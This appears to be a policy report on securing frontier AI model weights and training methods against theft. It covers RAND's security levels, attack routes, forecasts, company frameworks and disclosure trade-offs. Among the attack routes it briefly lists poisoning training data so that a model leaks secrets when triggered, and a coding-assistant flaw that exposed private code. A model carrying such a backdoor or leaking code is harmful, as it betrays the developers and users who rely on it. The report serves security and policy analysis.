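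The United States has tried restricting a foreign expert before. In 1950, it withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at Caltech whom officials suspected of being a communist. It held him under partial house arrest for five years, which officials hoped would be long enough for his knowledge to become outdated, and then let him go to China, where he went on to lead the country's missile programme.

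Paid leave of the kind DeepMind reportedly uses is a milder restriction. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year and rivals learn the leader's methods a year late. A researcher who joins a rival without taking leave brings a threefold advantage in methods. After six months of leave, rivals are only six months behind the methods the researcher knows, so the advantage falls to √3, or about 1.7-fold, and after a year it is gone. The researcher would keep their judgement, though it would be somewhat out of practice. A safety researcher on the same leave would also lose a year of work.

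## Expert judgements on how hard weights and methods are to protect

Paid leave slows the spread of one researcher's knowledge, but developers also have to guard against bribery, hacking and hidden microphones. The few public cases don't show which defences would work, so RAND asked specialists, first about protecting weights and then about protecting methods.

### Five attackers and five levels

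*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier developers and six government specialists in information security. It sorts possible attackers into five numbered classes by the people, time and money they have. It defines each security level as the protection needed to stop the attacker class with the same number.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of what the level adds for weights |
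|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Standard commercial security products, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | About ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but real access | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying difficult |
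| 4 | Leading state's standard operation | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Leading state's top-priority operation | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND also called for independent layers of defence so that one failure would not expose the weights, with two layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. In 2024 it judged level 5 "currently not possible" and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

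RAND listed 38 routes to the weights, most of which attackers had already used against real organisations. The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it against an average technology company with basic security. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the relevant route. Eight routes were feasible for states but not for criminals, so a company preparing only for criminals could overlook them.

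The scores are for a single operation, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The scores are also rough, because most experts commented on only a minority of the routes and RAND overruled them where known cases proved them wrong. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on published cases would therefore be too low, so it makes sense to ask people with access to secret ones.

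The experts mostly agreed about security levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

Experts also debated limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A thief could extract a two-terabyte file in two months at about 3 megabits per second, less than a high-definition video stream uses. A service that sends a billion answers a day, at two kilobytes each, sends out two terabytes daily. A limit on total traffic would therefore not stop a patient thief who could disguise weights as answers, though a limit on each machine might catch a careless thief.

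### How RAND studied methods

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same attacker classes to methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended and ten others contributed to separately. Beforehand, the participants filled in worksheets on which attacks were feasible and which defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

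Each expert judged, yes or no, whether a route was feasible for a given class of attacker. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5. They scored defences the same way, then compared the two scores to find security levels that were too weak or stricter than necessary.

A high score on this scale means that most of the experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it would probably succeed. An attack would get the top score if all 20 experts called it feasible, even if each thought it would work only one time in ten. Readers also can't check the individual scores, because the appendix that the report cites for the full results describes compartmentalization instead.

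The panel was small and consisted mostly of security specialists. Four worked in security engineering, four in security leadership, three on attacks through human sources and three on hardware. Only one was listed as an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel was a sensible group to ask how a spy would steal a method, but it had little expertise in how much a rival could do with it.

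### Forty-four ways to get a method

The 2026 list has 44 routes in nine categories, from software flaws and stolen passwords to armed break-ins. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues marked six of them as specific to methods:

- Former employees who share what they know.
- Elicitation, in which a spy draws out secrets through apparently innocent conversation.
- Watching or listening from outside a building.
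- Hiding a camera or microphone inside it.
- Shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person.
- Poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets when it meets a trigger.

Most of these would be of little use to someone stealing weights, because a terabyte file can't be copied by photographing a colleague's screen. A diagram on a whiteboard can be copied that way. The report cites experiments at 46 companies in 2016, where hired testers tried to capture sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and nearly half took less than 15 minutes.

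The workshop participants worried most about leaks through people, whether through bribery and blackmail or because employees unknowingly reveal too much at a conference or over dinner. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. Technical controls do little to prevent these accidental leaks, because they happen in conversation.

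The experts rated several routes as feasible even for an amateur with $1,000, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former staff, tricking employees, and malicious code hidden in the open-source software that developers use. All depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. In December 2022, for example, hackers replaced a component of PyTorch, a popular tool for building neural networks, with a malicious copy that stole data from the computers that installed it.

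A company's own AI tools can also leak methods. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest a secret technique to an employee who is not allowed to see it. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's assistant that let an attacker extract code from other people's private projects.

Three months after RAND published the list, prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in a conference room. If the accusation is true, he used one of the six new routes, and as an insider he would belong to the third class of attacker even if the device was cheap.

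The 2026 list leaves out distillation, which was on the 2024 list for weights, so a developer that closed all 44 routes would still be exposed to distillation.

### What the levels change at work

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the insight security levels (ISLs) with an imaginary company that has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr Chen works on a different team, which selects training data, and needs to know how well the new method works with different mixtures of data.

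At ISL1, employees have to log in securely and the company encrypts its messages, but any employee can read anything, including another team's full training recipe. An attacker who steals one employee's login can do the same. Google was at least partly in this position if Linwei Ding's lawyers were right about how many employees could open the documents he took.

At ISL2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the recipe team, who sends her a summary. This need-to-know sharing depends on managers' discipline. Employees receive security training and may not send sensitive findings by text message or personal email. When they leave, the company promptly cuts off their access and reminds them of what they agreed to keep secret.

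At ISL3 and above, software enforces the divisions. Each project has a codename and a list of authorised people, who sign a separate confidentiality agreement for it. Someone on the recipe team writes Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques. The system records the transfer and alerts security staff because the two projects have never exchanged information before. Employees can't use their own devices or USB drives for this work, and the company monitors their accounts for unusual behaviour.

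At ISL4, two people must approve Chen's request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the copy leaked. Employees leave their phones outside secure areas, which have no Wi-Fi, and may have their bags searched on the way out. They must report relationships that could expose them to pressure and get approval for foreign travel. The company reviews their papers that involve sensitive work before publication. It also bans coding assistants that run on another company's servers, and may plant slightly false versions of a recipe to trace a leak.

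At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, so she sends her request to an administrator who is not cleared to see the technical content. Two people write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it to her building on a storage device. The teams work on isolated sites, shielded so that nobody can pick up signals from the equipment. Nobody works from home, and some employees may have to live on the site. Access to the most sensitive methods may require a security clearance from one country's government, which many of today's researchers could not get.

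The first two levels are ordinary good practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already meet them. ISL3 is harder, but defence contractors already work in a similar way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that preparing for ISL4 and ISL5 could take years, because a company has to build special facilities, screen staff and check its suppliers, and might need help from the government.

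### Why compartments replace the central server

RAND's plan for protecting weights depends on keeping them in a few places. This is possible because researchers can query a model, or even train it further, through software that never reveals the weights. The developer can then reduce the number of people with direct access and put its strongest defences around a small number of machines.

Someone who works with a method usually has to understand it, so they can remember it even if the developer keeps the code on a central server. The developer's main remaining option is to limit how much any one person learns. Compartmentalization divides the research so that a spy on one team gets only that team's work. An attacker who wants everything must then recruit or hack someone in every compartment, so a complete theft gets harder as the number of compartments grows.

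Dividing secrets among teams is less effective if one idea contains most of the value, because a spy only needs to join the team that has it. It works better for a long training recipe with many parts, but such a recipe is already harder to steal because of its size.

Brundage points out that compartments may also slow research, because fewer people see each problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that ISL5's ban on belonging to more than one top-level compartment is especially difficult for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. A developer could protect its weights and methods at different levels, such as WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for methods.

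### Where the panel agreed

The 2026 panel agreed that compartments were essential, that insiders and human sources were among the biggest risks, and that ISL1 and ISL2 described basic good practice. The experts interviewed in 2024 also agreed about insiders and the lower levels, though they were thinking about weights. The conclusion about insiders is therefore more convincing than if it came from a single panel of 20.

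The experts disagreed about physical security measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most from the intelligence services considered them essential against a foreign state. The intelligence experts may know about attacks that the others have never seen, or they may be used to an environment where almost any precaution seems justified. The panel's overall view of these measures probably depended on how many of each kind of expert RAND invited.

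Measures that would badly disrupt research were the most controversial. Supporters acknowledged the disruption, and critics acknowledged that the measures would be needed to stop the strongest attackers. They disagreed about whether the methods being protected were valuable enough to justify the disruption, which RAND's study was not designed to assess.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately did not estimate the harm from any particular theft. They leave each organisation to decide which methods need protection and at what level. So their work supports the claim that methods are harder to protect than weights, but it can't show that protecting methods would prevent as much harm as protecting weights.

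The estimates may also be out of date, because the workshop took place 14 months before publication and AI models have become much better at hacking since then. RAND defines its attackers partly by their budgets, and the same budget now buys more hacking skill. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated attacks with a downloadable model for about $46 each, so an amateur with $1,000 could pay for about 20 of them, though the model never took over the whole network. Bribing an employee has probably not become cheaper in the same way.

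### Putting numbers on theft

Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (April 2025), which accompanies the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates what thieves will get and when. Dean split RAND's scale into one for weights (WSL) and one for secret methods, which he called the secrets security level (SSL).

Under Dean's definitions, a company reaches a given WSL if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing its best model's weights within two months. The SSL is based on the ten kilobytes of text that would reveal the most to a rival about the company's research in the past month. To reach a given SSL, the company must have a 95% chance of keeping the matching attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of that text.

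Dean compared one kilobyte of information about methods (about 170 words) with two terabytes of weights, and wrote that stealing methods should need about a million times less bandwidth. His figures actually give a ratio of two billion. He thought that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal the methods. However, the thief would have to choose the right kilobyte, and might not recognise it without understanding the research.

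The table gives his forecast for "OpenBrain", the fictional leading American company. He counted people as having access if they could see more than a tenth of the most useful recent secrets, and as compromised if they were leaking secrets to China, willingly or under pressure.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
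| Security level for methods | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| People with access to methods | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Compromised people | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dean started from a compromise rate of 0.5%, which he considered roughly consistent with the number of Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, and assumed it would rise to 1% by the end of 2026. The wartime rate may not apply to a modern company, but a small poll at a security workshop produced a similar figure. About ten people estimated, on average, a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers in a US government project would include a foreign spy or someone under coercion, even if the group had been selected to avoid this. That implies a rate of about 0.36% per person.

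These rates allow a rough calculation of how much compartments would help. Suppose 1% of a company's 2,000 people are compromised. Without compartments, at least one of them could almost certainly reach any given secret. If the company divides its people into groups of 100, the chance that a particular group contains a compromised person is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. For groups of 20 it is 18%. On these assumptions, compartments would protect most of the company's secrets only if they were small. The calculation also assumes that spies are spread at random, but a competent spy would try to join the most valuable group.

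Dean's forecast for weights relied partly on a poll of 27 people at a security workshop in November 2024. Twenty-one thought a state would probably steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030. Seventeen thought no company would achieve level 5 for its weights without legal pressure or strong incentives and government help. Fifteen disagreed that the government could get a frontier developer to level 5 within six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion. People who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than most, so these figures may be too pessimistic.

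### The forecast so far

Most of the forecast's dramatic events are set in 2027, but some of its earlier predictions can already be compared with what happened.

Dean expected the leading American company to be at level 2 for both weights and methods at the end of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants at an expert meeting in January 2026 thought security at many AI labs was still closer to that of a university or a start-up. Their view is consistent with a low level and might even suggest one below 2, but it was a general impression, not an audit of any company.

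He predicted level 3 for weights and level 2 for methods at the end of 2026. No public test shows whether any company has reached level 3. The leaks from Anthropic and Mercor in 2026 fit more easily with his low estimate for methods, since neither required a sophisticated attacker to target a frontier developer directly.

His predictions about China have been less accurate. He expected China to start combining its AI companies into a single national project around the middle of 2026. But in September, US agencies were still accusing six separate companies of distillation, and Moonshot and others continue to release competing models. He was right that leading Chinese companies would keep publishing their weights. He also expected China to stay about six months behind the best American models, including unreleased ones. On 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best publicly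 available models, but the gap to unreleased models may be larger.

AI systems seem to be at least as good at hacking as he predicted. He forecast that at the end of 2026 they would complete half of the tasks that take five top professionals five hours, or 25 person-hours. By July, the leading American models were completing an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack that would take one expert about 20 hours. The comparison is loose because the test network had no active defenders.

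The scenario's largest prediction, that China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, is not yet due. In the scenario, the US government finds out within a month. Dean polled about ten people, who put the chance of such quick discovery at 47%. He raised that slightly because the scenario assumes close government attention. If those people are right, the lack of a reported theft next spring would be only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.

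### Which to protect first

Some people who follow these forecasts think that weights need protection against a top-priority state operation first, and methods soon afterwards. They want weights protected at this level by the time AI speeds up AI research about tenfold, because a thief could use such a model for research without waiting for a training run. The developer would also have to keep outsiders from secretly using the model on the developer's servers, which would give them much of the benefit without stealing the weights.

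Dean's forecast has a similar order. He expected OpenBrain to reach level 5 for weights around the end of 2027. In his text, methods reach the same level three to six months later, in 2028, but his table gives December 2027. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted methods protected first. The two positions are compatible if Aschenbrenner was right that weights were worth little at the time, and models have since become good enough at research to make their weights more urgent to protect.

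Other people with experience in formal security doubt that either goal is achievable. They argue that no practical measure would protect a file in daily use for two years against a determined state, and that companies asked to accept the necessary isolation tend to adopt weaker measures instead. On this view, developers and governments should put more effort into limiting the damage after a theft.

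Limits on outgoing data could also protect weights less than Dean assumed. A thief inside the company could have the model write out many worked solutions and steal those instead. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in training R1. At 20 kilobytes each, that many examples would take up 16 gigabytes, less than 1% of a two-terabyte weight file. The thief would still need a good base model to train on them, but several are free to download.

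Work on protecting methods may have to start before work on protecting weights, even if weights need the strongest protection first. A developer can restrict a data centre's outgoing connections fairly quickly, but setting up separate sites, screening staff and dividing research into compartments small enough to be effective could take years. By the time a company knows it needs these measures, its current researchers will already have learned most of what it wants to protect.

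## Company practice: what developers protect and what secrecy costs

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections they plan to add when a model reaches them. California requires the largest developers to publish one, and New York will do so from January 2027. The theft provisions in these frameworks and laws mainly cover model weights. Several developers guard their research more strictly than these documents require, which limits what outsiders can learn about the risks of their models.

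### What the frameworks and laws cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, recommends an industry-wide standard of protection for each dangerous capability. If a model could help people with ordinary technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that small groups will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or "via theft of model weights". For models that could replace the rare experts able to design new weapons, or that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4, which should stop a leading state's standard operation.

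Anthropic promises less for itself. It writes that it cannot follow the recommendations alone, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. For new weapons, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones.

The policy mentions training methods mainly as something Anthropic may redact from its published risk reports to protect "technical details of our models and training methodologies". Anthropic also recommends internal compartments for developers whose models could automate AI research, but these are meant to stop employees from misusing the models. The policy sets no standard for protecting methods from spies.

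Anthropic's working plans are broader. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still lists the security measures the company described in October 2024. These include clearance levels and permissions for "training techniques and hyperparameters" (hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training), monitoring of who opens valuable intellectual property, fake weight files planted as bait, and office sweeps for hidden devices. Anthropic called the plans non-binding, though many of the measures were already in place. Its newer plan is to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, which could catch someone copying research notes as well as weights.

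Anthropic's formal security standard is narrower. In May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4, the company first applied AI Safety Level 3, its package of protections against theft and misuse. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the security half aims to protect model weights. That month, Anthropic also amended the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. RAND's experts considered insiders one of the biggest risks to methods.

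OpenAI and Google DeepMind also concentrate on theft of the model itself. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to strengthen security before a model became highly dangerous, so that nobody could get around its safeguards by copying the model. The April 2025 revision also ties stronger security to the model's capability, and some of its controls, such as limits on staff access, would protect research too. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework gave the purpose of its security measures as "preventing the exfiltration of models", and later versions use RAND's security levels for weights.

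California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a copy and used it without causing either, the developer would not have to report the theft under that definition. Theft of a training method does not count even if it leads to death or injury.

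The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident if it clearly increased the risk of severe harm, even if no one had been hurt. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it along the lines of California's law.

| Document | What it protects from theft | How it treats methods |
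|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | "Model weights" | As grounds for redaction; separate, non-binding plans restrict staff access |
| OpenAI, 2023 and 2025 frameworks | The model | No separate standard; some general controls would help |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 framework | "Models", meaning their weights | No separate standard |
| California, SB 53 | "Unreleased model weights" | Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish |
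| New York, RAISE Act | Model weights | No separate standard |

Concentrating on weights makes sense against a novice trying to make a weapon, because the novice needs a working model. It makes less sense for models that can automate AI research. In a footnote, Anthropic illustrates the normal pace of progress with a year in which compute triples and methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the rate of progress, one of Anthropic's tests for this threshold, would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still only tripled, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, and a one-year lead in methods would be worth 27 times the compute instead of three times.

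Something like this may already be happening on a smaller scale. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's recent speed-up. METR measured benchmark scores rather than efficiency, so the 27-fold figure is only an illustration. But stolen methods become more valuable as AI speeds up research, and the frameworks don't yet reflect this.

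### What companies do

In early 2023, a hacker entered an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work. By 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, the company had divided sensitive projects into "tents". While OpenAI was developing o1, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project's tent before discussing the model in a shared office. OpenAI also kept some technology on computers with no outside connection and used fingerprint scanners to restrict access to certain rooms. Dario Amodei said in a 2023 interview that Anthropic limits how many people know about each of its "compute multipliers", its term for methods that have the same effect as extra chips.

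RAND's third and fourth security levels for insights include these measures. But adopting a few of them doesn't put a company at either level, since an attacker can use any route the company has left open. If the prosecutors' account is right, OpenAI's tents did not stop an engineer from hiding a recorder in a room where executives discussed research plans.

Companies are also hiring people to look for spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforce data.

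| Company | Counterintelligence hires, 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. The companies have also recruited more senior people. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and a former deputy director of the CIA joined Anthropic's national security advisory council in 2025.

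The figures are a rough guide to how much the companies worry about espionage. Both AI developers grew very quickly, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. Job categories are also loose, and a "threat intelligence" specialist may investigate customers who misuse a model. Still, counterintelligence officers mainly deal with people who are bribed, coerced or careless, and such people are a bigger risk for methods than for weights.

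Security staff can do little if the target is their boss. Eric O'Neill, who used to work in FBI counterintelligence, told *Fortune* that an approach to an executive may begin with a business introduction, drinks or a dating app, and that by the time security staff raise concerns, the executive may be too emotionally involved to listen. He recommends training executives to recognise manipulation and giving others a way to intervene. Dividing research into compartments would not help much, since senior executives know what is in most of them.

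Developers also publish less than they used to. When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited competition and safety. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that researchers needed several colleagues' approval to publish. By the same calculation as for paid leave, a six-month delay gives a developer about a 1.7-fold advantage in efficiency, or less if rivals find the method themselves.

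### Anthropic's redactions and OpenAI's figures

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's staff interviewed Anthropic's researchers and saw the company's internal training records and test scores for its unreleased models. METR decided on its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers.

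The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This was difficult because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what they hid. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The secrecy therefore matters more, because outsiders might have interpreted the evidence differently. METR's team did not all agree that progress was about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier rate.

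Anthropic's August risk report shows what can be lost in a public version. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. The difference matters because a doubling is Anthropic's own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Protecting methods seems a weak reason for leaving out the 1.97 figure, since a rival could learn little from it about how to train a model.

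On 27 November, the UK House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

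The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that had to judge the risks. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is sensible, but confidential sharing is also risky. A parliamentary committee isn't set up to resist a foreign intelligence service, and each extra copy gives a spy another chance to steal the report. Anthropic could reduce the danger by letting a few members read the report in a secure room without taking notes. It already accepts some risk inside the company, since its policy is to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. The security specialists whom Dean polled estimated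 a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers includes a spy or a coerced person. The employees who receive the reports are less carefully chosen than the group in the poll, but a risk report is less useful to a rival than a training recipe.

OpenAI published its pretraining record on 22 November. Pachocki judged that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed the help the record gave competitors. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published their analysis for METR, and other readers soon suggested their own explanations. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for making a real sacrifice by sharing the data. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, also thanked OpenAI, adding that it had shared more than Anthropic.

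The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. OpenAI chose what to publish, and its figures show how much its models improved but not how it improved them. METR had looked into the reasons for Anthropic's progress, and some of that evidence may have been about particular methods, though outsiders cannot tell how much. Anthropic also published its own loss curve on 4 December, the day it refused the committee's request. Publishing results can still help rivals, because a sudden improvement in a competitor's loss shows them that something worked, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did.

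### What guarding research costs

Researchers read less of each other's work when they need permission. Brundage observes that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor when he wrote, so none could slow its research by half for security without falling behind. He thinks most security measures would slow research much less than that, but that adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive.

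How long secrecy extends a company's lead depends on how much it slows the company's own research. Suppose strict rules keep rivals a year behind a company's methods instead of six months, a one-time gain of six months. If the rules also halve the speed of the company's research, it loses that gain within the first year. If they slow its research by 5%, it loses about 18 days a year, and the gain takes ten years to disappear. This assumes that rivals do their own research at an unchanged pace. A rival that only copies the leader would slow down with it.

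Secrecy also means that fewer people check the results. In 2020, an OpenAI team published a rule for how large a network should be for a given amount of compute. A DeepMind team corrected the rule in 2022, after finding that developers had been making their networks too large. If both teams had kept their work secret, other developers might have gone on wasting compute on oversized networks. But publication helped all developers use compute more efficiently, including those who might misuse that gain.

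Safety research also benefits from checking, usually with less risk. After O'Brien and colleagues published their work on filtering hazardous text out of training data, Maiwald and colleagues estimated what it would cost an attacker to undo the safeguard, and other teams tested stronger methods. A developer that had kept the original finding secret might have relied on the safeguard without learning its limits.

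Restrictions meant for capability research can also hinder safety research, and some work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, is both. The *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear that it would look like a hostile act, although DeepMind said it does not block papers about security vulnerabilities. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, which protected the model from distillation but also kept outside researchers from checking that reasoning for signs of deception.

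### Brundage's case for guarding mainly weights

Brundage uses the term "security doomer" for someone who thinks that developers cannot protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He agrees with much of this view. He doubts that developers can protect most of their algorithmic secrets without unacceptable drawbacks, but he believes they can protect the weights of the most capable models.

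Brundage's argument depends on the fact that almost nobody, including customers and researchers, needs to handle the weights directly. Developers could therefore require several people to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre, and limit the kinds and daily amount of data that pass through its cables. He compares this with the private keys used to verify the identity of websites. Billions of people rely on those keys every day, but only a few tightly guarded machines hold them.

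He also thinks companies and governments could share the cost. He recommends that they invest in openly published designs for the software through which staff use a model, and in confidential computing, which keeps data protected even while a chip is working on it. He says confidential computing does not yet work at the scale of a frontier model. If developers built these tools together, none would fall behind its competitors by paying for them alone.

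Brundage argues that a secret method has value only because someone can use it to produce or run better weights on chips, which governments can control to some extent. That is a good reason to worry less about a criminal group that steals a training recipe, but it is less reassuring about a state or large company that already has the chips and can use stolen methods to train its own weights. In the worked example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute saves about five months by stealing the methods alone.

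Brundage accepts that some methods are worth protecting for a time. Basic protection, such as the need-to-know sharing in RAND's second level, need not be burdensome. If more than 160,000 Google employees really could open many of the documents in the Ding case, Google could have shut out most of those employees without slowing its chip designers. Basic measures do impose some burden, and Brundage points out that employees complain even about two-factor login. But they would stop many amateurs and opportunists, and would make a spy's work slower and easier to notice. Stricter measures, such as separate sites and security clearances, might drive researchers away, but a developer could reserve them for the few methods that will stay valuable for a long time.

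### When publication helps attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing AI research makes misuse more likely and when it helps people prevent it. Many AI researchers had taken their views on openness from computer security, where experts usually favour disclosing a software flaw once its maker has had time to fix it. Disclosure works well there because attackers may already know about the flaw, many people can help find a fix, and the maker can send an update to every user.

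Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers cannot assume the same of AI. Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. Its benefit to defenders depends on whether an effective countermeasure exists, how much publication helps people find it, and how hard it is to put into use. If someone publishes a way to generate convincing fake text, for example, no software update can stop people from being fooled. In biology, a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software fix.

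In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the weights of the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but it published a description of the model and its training. That August, two recent graduates of Brown University released a replica that they had trained on similar text with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own weights in November. Because OpenAI had published the method, withholding the weights could not keep a similar model from a small team that could afford the training. Replicating a frontier model would cost far more today, so a published method would help a well-funded company but not two graduates.

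On this approach, publishing a general training method is often a poor choice if few others have it and the developer fears misuse. A method that makes training cheaper gives an attacker a better model without showing anyone how to stop the attack, though it may also give defenders better tools. If several rivals have probably found the method already, secrecy mostly keeps it from independent researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the other benefits of publication, such as better medicine or cheaper software, so their analysis cannot settle whether publishing a paper does more good than harm.

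A developer can keep such methods secret and still publish its safety work, including how it tested a model for dangerous abilities, which safeguards failed and how it measured the failures. Anthropic does some of this in its risk reports. A finding about a broken safeguard is closest to a report of a software flaw, so the usual practice of warning the developer before publishing would suit it. That works less well for open-weight models, since the developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

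Someone still has to decide which parts are safety work, and a company deciding alone has a commercial reason to withhold too much. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company to state publicly whether they agree with its reasons for redacting a risk report and whether the redactions balance its interests fairly against the public's. The reviewers cannot reveal what Anthropic removed, so readers must trust their judgement. METR described that as far from ideal, and it did not endorse Anthropic's reasons for redacting its own assessment.
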